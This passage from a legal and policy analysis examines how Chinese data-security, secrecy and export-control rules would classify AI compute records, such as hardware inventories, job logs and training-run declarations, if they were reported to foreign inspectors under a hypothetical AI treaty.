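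In the third setting, a developer without a telecom licence owns the cluster and trains its own model on it. The telecom guideline does not apply, and the developer has no customer files or rental bills because it rents nothing out. It is still subject to MIIT's measures if it counts as a software or IT service company. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Wang Yuting (2021) concluded in *正当其时*, a commentary by the law firm Han Kun on the draft measures, that the measures would cover all such companies, and possibly companies that merely offer their services through an app.

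The developer would have to consult a separate guideline for industrial data, which includes criteria for the software and IT services industry. According to the industry bodies' draft compliance guide, that guideline's criteria also cover national security, the security of the industry's development and export-controlled items. An official could therefore reach the same result as for the campus, but would have to apply broader tests of harm rather than a list that names operating information.

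Perhaps few large developers fit this third description. A company that offers a chatbot to the public may need a licence for internet information services, and the telecom guideline covers providers of such services. If its chatbot has 100 million users, its level-three systems are important facilities too. The company could still argue that a cluster used only for internal training produces no telecom data, because the measures define telecom data as data from running a telecom business. That argument would be weaker if the same accelerators were also used to answer users' questions.

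The table shows how the telecom guideline alone would probably treat each record. "Not listed" means no entry clearly covers the record, though the national standard or a regulator's decision still could.

| Record | 12,000-rack campus | 400-rack site | Unlicensed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity file | Not listed; 60,000 contacts are too few | Not listed | None exists |
| Contract and billing record | Not listed | Not listed | None exists |
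| Hardware inventory | Important data | Not listed | Guideline does not apply |
| Job log | Disputed | Not listed | Guideline does not apply |
| Training-run declaration | Not listed for an ordinary commercial run | Not listed for an ordinary commercial run | Guideline does not apply |
| Regional or national total | Important if unpublished and revealing about the sector | Important if unpublished and revealing about the sector | Guideline does not apply |

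The developer's declaration poses a problem in the campus setting because it repeats part of the provider's inventory. The provider may not be allowed to tell a foreign body that its campus has 10,000 accelerators, but a developer that rents them and has no licence could declare the same fact without breaching the telecom guideline. MIIT would presumably notice and could designate such declarations as important data, or providers could forbid their customers by contract to disclose details of the site.

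### Why racks measure AI computing poorly

The invented accelerators each have a peak speed of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, giving a combined capacity of 4 EFLOPS. That is about 0.5% of the national AI computing power that CCSA reported, assuming both figures use the same numerical precision. The cluster's 313 racks are about 0.003% of the national total, so its share of the country's AI computing power is about 175 times its share of the racks.

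At 32 accelerators per rack, an AI-only site would need 320,000 accelerators to fill 10,000 racks, giving it a capacity of 128 EFLOPS, or about 16% of the national figure. A site could therefore be among the most powerful in the world and still be far below the rack threshold, which a campus full of ordinary web servers can pass without any accelerators.

Electric power is a somewhat better measure. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) approved several planned data centres with 3,000 standard racks and 18 megawatts each, which is 6 kilowatts per rack. If each hypothetical accelerator draws 500 watts, a rack of 32 needs 16 kilowatts for the accelerators alone. The whole cluster would draw 5 megawatts, as much as 833 of Shanghai's racks. So even if MIIT converted racks by power, the cluster would fall far short of 10,000 racks. The draft refers only to "server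 racks", which suggests a count of physical racks.

The cluster is also unlikely to reach the storage threshold of 500 petabytes. It would need 50 terabytes of storage for every accelerator, much more than training a language model normally requires.

The threshold is still reasonable for the guideline's main purpose, keeping public networks running. The failure of a 10,000-rack data centre could interrupt the services of thousands of businesses, while the failure of a training cluster would mostly delay one developer. The number of racks is a fair measure of how many people depend on a site, but protecting information about China's AI capacity would require a threshold in accelerators or FLOP per second.

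The company-based test fills part of the gap by covering the largest cloud companies' smaller sites if their systems have the required security grade. It would still miss a specialised AI cloud with a modest valuation. The regulator's power to designate other facilities could fill the rest, but operators would not know which facilities were covered until the regulator designated them.

### Whether a job log belongs to the facility or the customer

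At the 12,000-rack campus, the job log's grade depends on whether one describes it as "operating information" about the data centre, which the guideline lists as important, or as a record of the customer's business, which the guideline does not list. Article 8 of MIIT's measures lists both operation and maintenance data and business service data as categories, but does not specify where usage records belong.

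There is a good case for treating the log as facility data. The provider's systems produce it, and the provider decides how long to keep it and what to use it for. It shows how heavily the accelerators, power supply and network are loaded, as monitoring data ordinarily does. In its 2025 guide, MIIT also expects companies that supply computing power to monitor its use in real time and to respond to abnormal use by adjusting or suspending the service. A provider that tells MIIT it collects usage data to keep the facility secure would struggle to argue that the data are unrelated to the facility.

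The same guide also supports the opposite view. It forbids operators to collect, use or pass on "customer data" without the customer's authorisation, unless another law provides otherwise, and it leaves customers to identify their own important data. If the log is customer data, the developer should decide its grade, and the provider needs the developer's permission before giving it to anyone else. But the guide does not define customer data. China Law & Practice's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025), a summary of the notice that introduced the guide, emphasises protecting customers' own training datasets. A log that the provider's machines write about the customer is less clearly the customer's than a dataset the customer uploads.

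The telecom guideline's wording gives the customer's side more support. Clause 6.1 describes this group as data that can reflect the "overall" planning, construction and operation of an important facility. The log of one job on 313 racks reveals little about the other 11,687. The same job would occupy 78% of the racks at the 400-rack site, so its log would describe most of that facility, but the site is too small for the rule to apply.

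The practical consequences also count against a broad reading. Business customers of a cloud service, some of them abroad, can normally look up their own usage. If every job log at a large campus were important data, showing a customer abroad its own usage page would be an export of important data, and the provider would first need a security assessment. MIIT is very unlikely to have intended this, which would make it difficult for large Chinese cloud companies to serve foreign customers.

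For a single job, the customer's reading seems better, at least for the start and end times, the number of accelerators and the average utilisation. It is weaker for network traffic and rack-by-rack power use, which a customer has little need to see.

A provider that hands over many logs at once is more likely to reveal the facility's overall operation. The full set of logs needed for compute accounting would do so on any reading of that phrase. Even logs from only the 40 largest customers might come close to doing so, if those customers used most of the accelerators. A provider could reveal less by reporting only jobs above the treaty's threshold and leaving out the capacity of the rest of the site, but inspectors would then find it harder to rule out undeclared runs.

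The same log can be operating information about a facility and also contain data that the provider may not share without the customer's permission. A careful provider would therefore get the developer's written consent and separately ask its local regulator how to grade the log. It can ask when it files its catalogue. A regulator that accepts a catalogue without job logs has not necessarily decided that they are general data, since it may not have noticed the omission.

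## What published export lists say about computing, AI and sensitive customers

Apart from MIIT's guideline, the most concrete published descriptions of important data are in the negative lists of China's free-trade zones. A negative list covers a few industries and sets out which of their data need a review or filing before export. Other data from those industries may be exported freely. The Tianjin, Beijing and Shanghai lists do not include compute usage records as a category, but several entries cover information that such records contain.

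### How a negative list works

The CAC's March 2024 rules allow the zones to write these lists. Under Beijing's 2026 management measures, officials ask companies what data they need to export, identify the important data in that data, and pick the business situations in which exports are urgent and frequent. The city's Party cyberspace commission approves the list, and the city files it with the CAC and the National Data Administration.

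A company that wants to use the list applies to its district government, which has ten working days to give a first opinion before the city authorities review the application. If the data are on the list, the company needs an outbound security assessment or, for smaller amounts of personal information, a standard contract or certification. If the data belong to a listed industry but are not on the list, the company may export them freely, and the filing is valid for three years. If the industry is not listed, the ordinary national rules apply.

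That last rule decides the matter for the invented cloud provider, because Beijing's list covers nine industries and cloud computing is not one of them. The list's section on retail and modern services covers consumer software and IT companies, but only for personal information in membership schemes. The provider's inventory and job logs are not on the list, but that does not mean the provider can export them freely.

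The lists also apply to few companies. Beijing's list covers organisations that are registered and export data in specified areas, which have included the whole city since May 2026. Shanghai's 2025 edition has a similar registration rule and excludes operators of critical information infrastructure, so a large cloud company with that designation could not use it. Beijing's list excludes core data, and both cities leave controlled technology to the export-control laws. A company must still identify and report its important data, which Jiangsu's management measures also require.

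### Entries on hardware, electricity and customers

Tianjin released the first negative list in May 2024. It has 13 main classes and 46 subclasses, according to Xinhua's *Tianjin Issues Negative List for Outbound Data* (2024). Tianjin arranged the list by theme instead of by industry, and the themes include telecommunications, internet services, and science and technology, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Tianjin's list is therefore more likely than Beijing's to cover a cloud provider's data.

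Beijing's 2024 classification rules, an annex to its management measures, give examples of important data for industries whose regulators have not set their own criteria. The examples extend well beyond the industries on the negative list. A company whose data match an example may have to treat them as important and seek a national security assessment, even though it gets no easier route under that list.

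The table matches the relevant entries to compute records.

| Entry | Source | Closest record | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design data for major computing equipment | Tianjin list, Beijing rules | Hardware inventory | Poorly, since an inventory contains no designs |
| Domestic share of key electronic components | Tianjin list, Beijing rules | Hardware inventory | Well, if the inventory gives chip models |
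| Raw power-consumption data of the largest electricity users | Tianjin list | Job log | Only for a very large site |
| Construction and supply-chain data of systems graded level three or above | Tianjin list | Hardware inventory | Well |
| Records of military and government customers | Tianjin list, Beijing rules | Customer identity file, bill, job log | Well, for those customers only |
| AI training data, source code and key component data | Beijing rules | Training-run declaration | Poorly, unless code or data are attached |

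The entry on the domestic share of components is relevant to hardware inventories. If 7,000 of the invented cluster's 10,000 accelerators were Chinese, an inventory listing their models would reveal a domestic share of 70% at that site. One site's share would reveal little about the country, but the inventories of all large sites would show how far China still depends on foreign chips. A provider could leave out makers and models and report only speeds and quantities to avoid revealing the share. But an inspector could often guess the model from the speed, and could no longer check serial numbers.

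The electricity entry probably concerns grid companies' meter data more than cloud records. The invented cluster's accelerators draw 5 megawatts, probably too little to make their owner one of a large city's biggest electricity users. A 12,000-rack campus at 6 kilowatts per rack would draw 72 megawatts and might well be one of them. Its combined job logs would reproduce much of the information in its meter data.

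Tianjin's entry on graded systems is broader than the telecom guideline in one respect, because it depends only on the security grade, while the guideline also considers the operator's value or user numbers. The 400-rack operator's inventory fell outside the guideline, but the operator could still have to treat its supply-chain data as important if it were registered in Tianjin and its system had that grade.

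Sensitive customers appear in almost every list. Tianjin's entry covers service records of military, government and critical-infrastructure customers. Beijing's rules cover data from "recording and tracking" military-industry and government customers. The car section of Beijing's list includes undisclosed information from connected-car services to such customers, and Shanghai's reinsurance section also covers sensitive customers. A list for cloud computing would almost certainly include them too. This affects only a few of the files relevant to a treaty.

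### Training data and training-run records

Beijing is the only one of the three cities with a section on AI. Its title, "AI training data", could be confused with records of training runs. Training data are the texts, images and recordings a model learns from, while a training-run record shows how much computing the training used. The developer in the invented case could declare 10,000 accelerators, 60 days and 8.3×10²⁴ FLOP without revealing any of its training data.

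The notes to the 2025 edition of Beijing's list define training data as the personal information and important data in the input samples used to train machine-learning models, and they limit the training-data section to text, speech and images. A FLOP total is not an input sample, so a declaration of one falls outside that section and under the national rules.

The section's first entry makes this less certain. It covers "high-value sensitive data" from research and development that relate to the industry's competitiveness, and its examples are source code, key component data, control programs, foundation model data, data-mining results and test data. Most of these are not input samples either. An official could argue that the drafters meant to protect the whole development process, including records of how efficiently a company trains models. "Key component data" might seem to cover accelerators,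 but its place between source code and control programs suggests it means software components.

The definition is the better guide because the drafters wrote it to set the section's scope. The examples also describe things a competitor could use directly, whereas a duration and a FLOP total would be of little direct use. A detailed job log showing how the developer spread its model over thousands of chips would be harder to classify.

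A developer might prefer its declaration to fall inside the section, because data that belong to a listed industry and match no entry may leave China freely, while data outside that industry remain under the national rules. The developer could ask its district to treat the declaration as unlisted training data, but the definition makes that difficult.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also calls for training code and data. Beijing's first entry gives source code as an example, and its second covers training data whose leak could endanger national security. An agreement that called only for information on hardware, duration and total computation would avoid both entries.

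Shanghai's only AI entry is similar. It covers AI datasets built from sensitive Chinese weather data but exempts weather models and the datasets they produce. The officials who wrote it were worried about the observations used to train models. The entry does not mention computing use.

### What changed in 2026

Beijing released the 2025 edition of its negative list for outbound data transfers on 11 May 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing expands negative list of outbound data transfer* (2026) reports that the list now also covers the medical device, autonomous driving, trade logistics and banking industries. The AI section barely changed. An entry on export-controlled data became a note referring companies to the export-control laws, and the entries on source code and harmful content stayed.

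The accompanying classification rules changed more. They keep the AI examples and the one on military and government customers, but drop a subclass on outsourced services, which covered data from work that foreign clients commission from Chinese companies and data on important service customers. Records of a foreign developer renting accelerators in Beijing could have fallen under that subclass. Under the new rules, companies are to use YD/T 3867 for telecom data. A Beijing cloud provider unsure how to classify a job log therefore has to return to MIIT's guideline, which leaves the question about operating information open.

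A new entry for trade logistics covers customs records, which can include AI companies' hardware imports. It counts these records as important data when they belong to leading companies in chip making, AI and other strategic industries. The entry applies when a logistics company or platform handles a quarter of such a company's import and export records in a year, or more than 1,000 declarations. Suppose the invented cluster's 1,250 servers had arrived in 125 shipments, each with its own declaration. If the owner made 400 declarations that year, the company that handled those shipments would hold 31% of them, which is above the one-quarter threshold. The entry does not bind the cloud provider, even though its inventory could list the same servers. But it shows that Beijing's officials regard a partial record of an AI company's purchases as sensitive.

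The banking section of Beijing's list, by contrast, is good evidence that Beijing does not regard customer checks as a security matter in themselves, though cloud providers cannot rely on it. Proposed identity checks for compute customers follow banking rules, and this section covers the banks' own checks, including the names, birth dates, nationalities and addresses of corporate customers' owners, directors and contacts. A bank needs a security assessment for this information only above 10 million people a year, or one million for more sensitive items such as identity documents and tax numbers. A bank with files on 60,000 people would be far below both limits and below those for a standard contract.

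Guangxi's 2025 list is stricter about business information. It covers credit and due-diligence data that reveal the state of a key industry or its supply chain, according to DLA Piper. A file recording why each of the 40 largest AI customers wants computing power might reveal that about the AI industry.

On 24 April 2026, Shanghai extended its list to the whole city and added meteorology to the fields already covered, which were reinsurance, shipping and commerce. *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026), from the business advisory publication China Briefing, counts 109 data items in the new edition. It also reports that Shanghai's classification rules have 13 sectors and 40 subcategories, the same numbers as Beijing's new rules, so the two cities may have worked from a common model. The 2024 preface had a clause on international treaties, which the new edition omits.

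### What the absence of compute records shows

The absence of accelerators from these lists is little evidence that officials examined compute records and found them harmless. The cities choose industries by export demand, and companies have had little reason to send foreign governments their job logs. The users that Beijing's government names are Bayer, Samsung and Sanofi. DLA Piper's survey of other zones lists industries such as tourism and deep-sea work in Hainan, cars in Chongqing and online wholesale trade in Zhejiang.

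Beijing's AI section is somewhat better evidence. By the time officials revised it, about 20 months later, computing power had become a central issue in AI policy, but they added nothing on compute use. However, the section is about training data, so they may have left out compute use because it was off topic.

Regulators also use criteria that they haven't published. Under Beijing's measures, companies must give priority to criteria that a regulator has issued publicly or circulated within the industry. In *行稳致远* (2026), a commentary on car data, Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues at Han Kun mention a guide to important data from connected cars that the authorities had sent only to selected recipients. MIIT could have sent large cloud companies a similar document on computing power, so data missing from the public lists may still be restricted.

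### How the car guide replaced vague categories with numbers

The rules on car data show what could happen if regulators addressed compute records directly. Earlier rules classified broad types of car data as important, including traffic flows that reflect economic activity and operating data from charging networks. Companies could not tell how much data they could have before it counted as important. In early 2026, MIIT, the CAC and six other departments published a national guide with 27 categories of data, 51 data items and, by Han Kun's count, 29 rules for deciding which are important.

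Many of the rules set a quantity threshold. Traffic data that reflect the economy of a prefecture-level area become important data after 30 days. Raw images of real surroundings become important data at 2,000 hours of footage or 10 million pictures. For many kinds of sensor data, the threshold is 100,000 vehicles from which the data are collected.

The vehicle-charging rules are the closest to compute usage. The guide separates technical readings, such as power, voltage and battery temperature, from charging records, which contain the account, start and end times, place, quantity and cost. Technical readings count as important data when they come from 100,000 vehicles. Charging records count when a company has sent abroad the records of a million people since 1 January. A cloud provider's data divide the same way, into measurements from the machines and billing records for each customer.

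These numbers would not transfer well. The invented provider has 30,000 customers, but one of them rents 10,000 accelerators, so counting customers would miss the scale of that customer's use. Counting accelerators would work better, but 100,000 of them at the invented speed would be about 5% of the national AI capacity that CCSA reported, a far larger share than 100,000 cars are of China's traffic. A compute guide might instead combine a share of a province's accelerators with a period of time, such as 10% for 30 days. If the province had 5% of national capacity, the invented cluster, with about 0.5% of national capacity for 60 days, would be right around the 10% threshold and well past the 30-day one.

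The guide also treats the configuration of core systems and the internal network map as important data once a platform serves a million vehicles, or 500,000 if it also updates certain driving functions. Han Kun's lawyers warn cloud companies that host such platforms not to let foreign staff see these data. The rule covers software versions, addresses and login methods, so a list of accelerators would not be covered, but a detailed inventory that includes the network links might be.

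The drafters did not set numerical thresholds for all car data. Design documents, source code and driving algorithms are important if they "may affect" national technological security or the industry's competitiveness, and Han Kun finds no list or measure for deciding when they do. Regulators can also declare other car data important. Much would therefore depend on whether officials saw a training-run declaration as a usage record, like a charging bill, which would lead naturally to a threshold, or as evidence of a technical achievement, which would not.

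Foreign pressure may have helped to produce the numbers. Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, which translates parts of the guide, reports that European officials had complained in talks with China that the definition of important data was vague. It describes the guide as likely part of China's response. However, those talks concerned carmakers that wanted data for their own business, not a foreign inspectorate.

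### Whether the lists preview national policy

DLA Piper considers the lists the clearest guidance so far on important data and thinks they may indicate how national regulators reason. Some evidence supports this. According to Beijing's official explanation, the national data security coordination mechanism approved the city's first list. It also approved Shanghai's. In a 2025 article on the system, Shan Boshen, Ding Yu and Zuo Xiaodong describe the lists as experience for refining the national export rules. Huld, in *The “Negative Lists” Easing Data Export in China’s FTZs*, reports proposals for a single national list. The car guide exempts unlisted data that a zone's companies export in line with the zone's rules.

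A zone can also use another zone's entries without national action. Beijing may adopt another zone's list for a particular field after its own risk assessment, and its aviation section already refers companies to Fujian's entries on aircraft repair. If Tianjin or Shanghai wrote a section on cloud computing, Beijing could adopt it.

The car entries give this view less support, because in this industry Beijing mostly followed the national ministries. Charging-network data first became a category in national rules. The national guide, which uses counts of vehicles and people, came out three months before the city's 2025 edition added its regional share. The city's edition also has companies treat data as important in Beijing if it is important under the national guide.

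The city of Beijing already leaves telecom data to MIIT's guideline and will likely do the same for compute, since its measures give a regulator's criteria priority over the city's own. The zone lists are good evidence of what Chinese officials worry about, above all sensitive customers and dependence on foreign chips. But companies outside the zones cannot rely on them, and a Beijing cloud provider would need to ask MIIT for a firm answer about its job logs.

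## When records become core data, state secrets or controlled technology

MIIT could also decide that a compute record is core data, the category above important data. Secrecy law applies to records the state has classified, and export-control law applies to records that would give a foreigner controlled technology. Different authorities enforce these laws, so a company with the CAC's permission to export a record may still break the law by sending it.

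### How core data differs from important data

Article 21 of the Data Security Law, in the National People's Congress text, requires a "stricter management system" for core data but does not describe that system. Its definition of core data does little to distinguish it from important data, which can also concern national security. Later texts separate the two by how severe the harm would be and how far it would spread.

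The national standard GB/T 43697-2024, in CISTEC's translation, defines core data as a subset of important data. Core data cover much of a field, group or region, or are unusually precise, large in scale or deep, and their illegal use or sharing could directly affect "political security". In Chinese official usage, that term mainly means the security of Communist Party rule, which a list of accelerators is unlikely to threaten. But the standard's grading rules go beyond this definition and also count data as core if a leak would seriously harm another key field of national security, or if the responsible authorities have assessed the data as core.

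MIIT's tests for its own sector do not mention political security separately. The table condenses Articles 10 and 11 of MIIT's measures.

| What a leak would harm | Important data | Core data |
|---|---|---|
| National security, including technology and networks | A threat | A serious threat |
| Key fields such as AI | An effect | A serious effect |
| The industry | A serious effect on its development or operation | A major effect on the industry, its leading companies, critical information infrastructure or key resources |
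| Services and production | A major security incident or accident | Widespread shutdowns, or the paralysis of networks and services |

The measures do not quantify "serious" or "major". The CAC's draft guide for financial data gives examples of economic harm that suggest the scale officials have in mind. Especially serious harm, the level for core data, includes widespread shutdowns across a province, while serious harm includes direct effects on a city or on several companies in an industry.

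Most compute records would not meet these tests, because leaking a bill or job log would not shut anything down. The most plausible argument for core status is that a foreign government could use a leaked inventory to cut off a leading company's chip supply, which would have a major effect on the company. This harm is indirect, so the argument is weak for the invented cluster, though it is stronger for records that cover many sites.

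### How companies identify and export core data

Companies have little public guidance on identifying the core data that belong in their catalogues, because the telecom guideline covers only important data. The draft of YD/T 3867 says companies can identify core data using "relevant policy documents", which it does not name. A provider therefore can't use the published texts alone to rule out that its records are core data, and may find out only when the regulator reviews its catalogue.

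Article 21 of MIIT's final measures allows a company to export core data if it truly needs to and passes an outbound security assessment. The first draft, in 2021, banned such exports. The second draft, in February 2022, removed the ban and applied the same rule to core and important data, as Han Kun's lawyers noted at the time. Regulators do not appear to have published any approval of a core data export, and a company should probably not expect approval without high-level political support.

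MIIT also controls transfers of core data inside China. Under Article 24, before giving core data to another organisation, a company must assess the risks and submit the transfer to its local regulator, which passes it to MIIT for review. This could affect a treaty under which a Chinese research institute would merge providers' inventories before sending them abroad. If the inventories were core data, MIIT would have to review each provider's transfer before the institute received the data.

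The penalties are also higher than for ordinary data mistakes. Article 45 of the Data Security Law sets fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan for breaches of the core data rules that harm national sovereignty, security or development interests. Authorities can also revoke the company's licence, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

### State secrets and work secrets

The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets took effect on 1 May 2024. It defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that an authority has classified through a legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a set time. Such matters can involve economic development, science and technology, as well as defence and foreign affairs. The law sets three levels of secrecy, which normally last up to 10, 20 and 30 years respectively.

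Classifying a record as a state secret requires a formal decision. Central and provincial bodies can classify records at any level of secrecy, while city-level bodies can use only the two lower levels. If it is unclear whether a record is secret, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. A private cloud company normally has no power to classify its own records.

A compute provider can hold secrets that belong to its customers. A defence institute that hires a company for classified work must sign a confidentiality agreement with it, and some kinds of work also require a secrecy licence. The law also forbids connecting classified systems to public networks without the required protection. Classified computing should therefore run on an isolated cluster, so a log from the provider's ordinary rental pool is less likely to be secret. But the provider's billing department may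 still know who rents the isolated cluster and how large it is.

Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, someone who illegally supplies material to a foreign body can be guilty of supplying state secrets even if the material has no secrecy mark. This applies if the person knew, or should have known, that the material concerned national security and interests. A provider that knows its customer designs weapons would find it hard to claim ignorance.

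The 2024 revision also added a requirement that state bodies guard against leaks from aggregating or linking data, and protect any data that become state secrets once combined. If MIIT merged the inventories of fifty providers, the result could be a state secret even if no single inventory was.

Work secrets are matters that state bodies produce or obtain in their work and that are less serious than state secrets but would still have some adverse effect if leaked. The law leaves the details to separate rules. A ministry's unpublished plan to double its rented computing power might be a work secret, and its cloud provider could learn of it from a draft contract.

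*Understanding China's Data Regulatory Regime*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, shows that a November 2021 draft of the State Council's data regulations listed work secrets and unpublished government data as important data. The final regulations of 2024 dropped the list and left both state secrets and work secrets to secrecy law. An outbound security assessment therefore does not authorise a provider to export either kind of secret. The provider would need permission under the secrecy rules, and in practice would have to start by asking the customer.

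### Data that carry controlled technology

Article 25 of the Data Security Law applies export controls to data that are controlled items. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), and expressly includes technical documents and other data related to them. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses dual-use exports, and its *公布2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025) introduced the current list of items that need a licence.

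This law also applies inside China. A Chinese company needs permission to give a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual even if the item never crosses the border. Treaty negotiators might try to avoid the data export rules by having foreign inspectors read records on paper in a Chinese data centre, but the provider would still need a licence if the records contained controlled technical data.

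Ordinary compute records contain little controlled technical information. An inventory may list controlled chips by model and serial number, but it does not show how to make them. Appendix G of the national standard gives design principles, process flows and production methods as examples of data on export-controlled items.

A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export from China, or may export only with a licence, whether or not they have a military use. Beijing's 2024 classification rules gave data on these technologies as an example of important data. A technical log could therefore need both a MOFCOM licence and an outbound security assessment.

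### The 2026 draft on AI technology

China moved to add AI models to the catalogue in 2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe July press reports that Beijing was considering export limits on advanced models. Leaders of Chinese AI labs told them at the time that the government had not pressed the labs to stop releasing models openly.

The draft followed on 16 October in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). It would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Adding computing clusters brings the catalogue closer to compute records, but the exact techniques and thresholds are in an annex. Public comment closed on 15 November.

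The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies it adds across all fields and restrict exports of the rest. The bans would cover AI that generates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

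Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must already register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the listed technologies, and they must also register exports that are under way. Registration covers sales of the technology, licences to use it abroad, and cases where its owner comes under foreign control. MOFCOM can also require it in other cases. A report to a treaty body doesn't fall under any of the three named transactions, so a provider probably doesn't have to register one unless MOFCOM tells it to.

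Once the catalogue is final, the test may be broader. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Running a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website would not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also highlights the API exception. The data rules are stricter, since they treat remote access as an export. A foreign customer could therefore use a restricted Chinese model without a technology licence, while a treaty inspector might need the CAC's approval to look up how many accelerators were used to train it.

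Some of the draft's exceptions could matter to an international agreement. The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry also promises nearly automatic licences for new open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China helped found in July 2026, would get further help with exports needed for joint rule-making. Compute reporting is not on either list, but China could add it without changing the catalogue's structure. The organisation would be poorly suited to a deal with the United States, however, because its 29 founding signatories include no major Western democracy, according to Graylin and colleagues.

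Since 1 July 2026, Article 13 of the State Council's overseas investment regulation has also barred Chinese investors with operations abroad from passing restricted technology or "related data" abroad without permission. According to China Briefing's *What China's New ODI Regulation Mean for Multinationals* (2026), this includes transfers through training, technical guidance and staff postings. A cloud company that sent engineers from China to explain its cluster logs to an overseas subsidiary would therefore have to check whether they might reveal restricted technology or related data.

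### A job log from a military research institute

If a military research institute rents 800 accelerators from the provider for 20 days, the log shows when the institute was working and on what scale, though not what it computed. If the institute has classified the project or its computing arrangements, the log is very likely a state secret. If it has not, the log may still be a work secret or come under separate rules for military data. Under MIIT's measures, other rules govern military data and state secrets, and the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence is responsible for defence-industry data.

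The provider almost certainly could not export this log by the ordinary route, but it is much less clear which label applies. The institute's classification decision would largely determine that. If the institute confirmed that the job was open research, such as a published weather model, the log would lose its secrecy protection. It could still be important data, because the published lists specifically include records of military customers.

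Leaving out a job's log would not completely hide the job. A 10,000-accelerator cluster offers 4.8 million accelerator-hours in 20 days. If inspectors received logs for every other job, totaling 4,416,000 hours, they would see a gap of 384,000 hours, equal to 800 accelerators over 20 days. They could not tell whether those accelerators had worked or stood idle, so they could not rule out an illegal training run, which would leave the same gap.

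### A complete inventory of accelerators at a national computing hub

China has designated eight regions as national computing hubs, each with data centres that belong to many companies. CCSA reported 788 EFLOPS of national AI computing power. A hub with 15% of that would have about 118 EFLOPS, or 295,000 accelerators of the kind in the invented case. No single provider would normally hold an inventory of all of them, but a local government or MIIT's local office might, and could then classify the inventory as a state secret or treat it as a work secret.

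If a company did hold the full inventory, it would almost certainly be important data, because it would be detailed and extensive and would describe facilities that the telecom guideline already protects. Core status is a real possibility but less likely. The inventory's coverage and precision point towards it, but a leak would also have to do serious harm, and foreign governments already know part of what the inventory would show. Chinese practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's accelerators were about two generations behind the leading foreign chips, and that training the best models still relied largely on foreign hardware reached through partners abroad. The inventory would give a rival exact numbers, which would be useful but perhaps not enough to cause serious harm.

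If MIIT's unpublished criteria for core data include an entry on compute usage records, that entry would determine whether the records are core data. Otherwise, the answer would depend mostly on what else the records contained. Network maps or the locations of military and government systems would make core status much more likely. A rounded total for the whole hub would be unlikely to count as core data, but it could still be important data if nobody had published it.

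### A national total that the government publishes

Suppose MIIT itself publishes a figure like CCSA's 788 EFLOPS, and a Chinese company includes it in a report to a treaty body. In this example, the clearest of the four, the figure is general data because repeating a published number does no new harm.

The answer changes if the company adds anything the government has not published, such as each province's share or the percentage of capacity in use. It also matters who published the figure. If a total leaked onto a blog, a company that confirmed it to a foreign body would be adding official-sounding evidence that it was correct, even though the total was already widely known. The company should therefore copy the published figure exactly and cite the government's own page.

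### A log that reveals a training method

A very detailed job log could show how the developer trained its model. In the invented case, suppose the traffic records show that groups of 8 accelerators exchange data almost constantly and 16 such groups pass results along a chain. An engineer could infer that each copy of the model was spread over 128 accelerators. The cluster would then hold 78 copies on 9,984 accelerators, with 16 left as spares. Timing data could also show how often the developer saved its training progress and how quickly it recovered from failures.

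If the final catalogue lists the method and the log is detailed enough for someone to copy the method, the log most likely contains restricted technology. This is the least certain of the four answers, because the catalogue's thresholds might exclude the method and MOFCOM might not regard an inspection report as a technology export. Chinese developers often describe their training methods in papers, and prior publication would probably remove the need for a technology licence. The log could still be important data under the national standard, whose examples include technical plans and test data.

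If the method came from a classified state research programme, secrecy law would apply instead, and a MOFCOM licence would not be enough. For a commercial developer, it is simpler to make the log less detailed. An hourly average for the whole cluster would still give inspectors the utilisation figure without showing how the developer divided up its model.

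## The 2024 rule for data nobody has declared important

Most compute records are neither state secrets nor controlled technology, and no Chinese authority has publicly said whether they are important data. Since March 2024, the CAC's Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows have exempted a company from the outbound security assessment for important data if no authority has declared its data important. A cloud provider still has to check its own records and report what it finds, and its customer identity files are covered by separate rules for personal information.

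### What Article 2 allows

The CAC passed the Provisions in November 2023 but did not release them until 22 March 2024, just before a forum in Beijing for foreign chief executives. Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* (2024) suggests that the timing was a gesture to foreign companies, which had long complained that the export rules were strict and vague. Article 13 gives the Provisions priority over the CAC's older rules on assessments and standard contracts.

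The English text of Article 2 in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024) requires data handlers to identify and declare important data. It exempts them from applying for an assessment if the relevant departments or regions have neither notified them that the data are important nor announced it publicly.

The draft for comment contained only the relief. According to Geopolitechs, officials concerned with national security wanted the duty added because a company might hold important data that no authority knew about. Regulators had also disagreed about whether they could publish their catalogues, so the final wording allows either a public announcement or a private notice.

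Before March 2024, a provider that was unsure whether its job logs were important data risked exporting important data by accident. Now it needs a security assessment to export them as important data only if a regulator has declared them important. Export controls, secrecy law and confidentiality clauses in contracts still apply, so a provider that had promised to keep a customer's usage private would break that promise by reporting it.

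### The duty to identify and report

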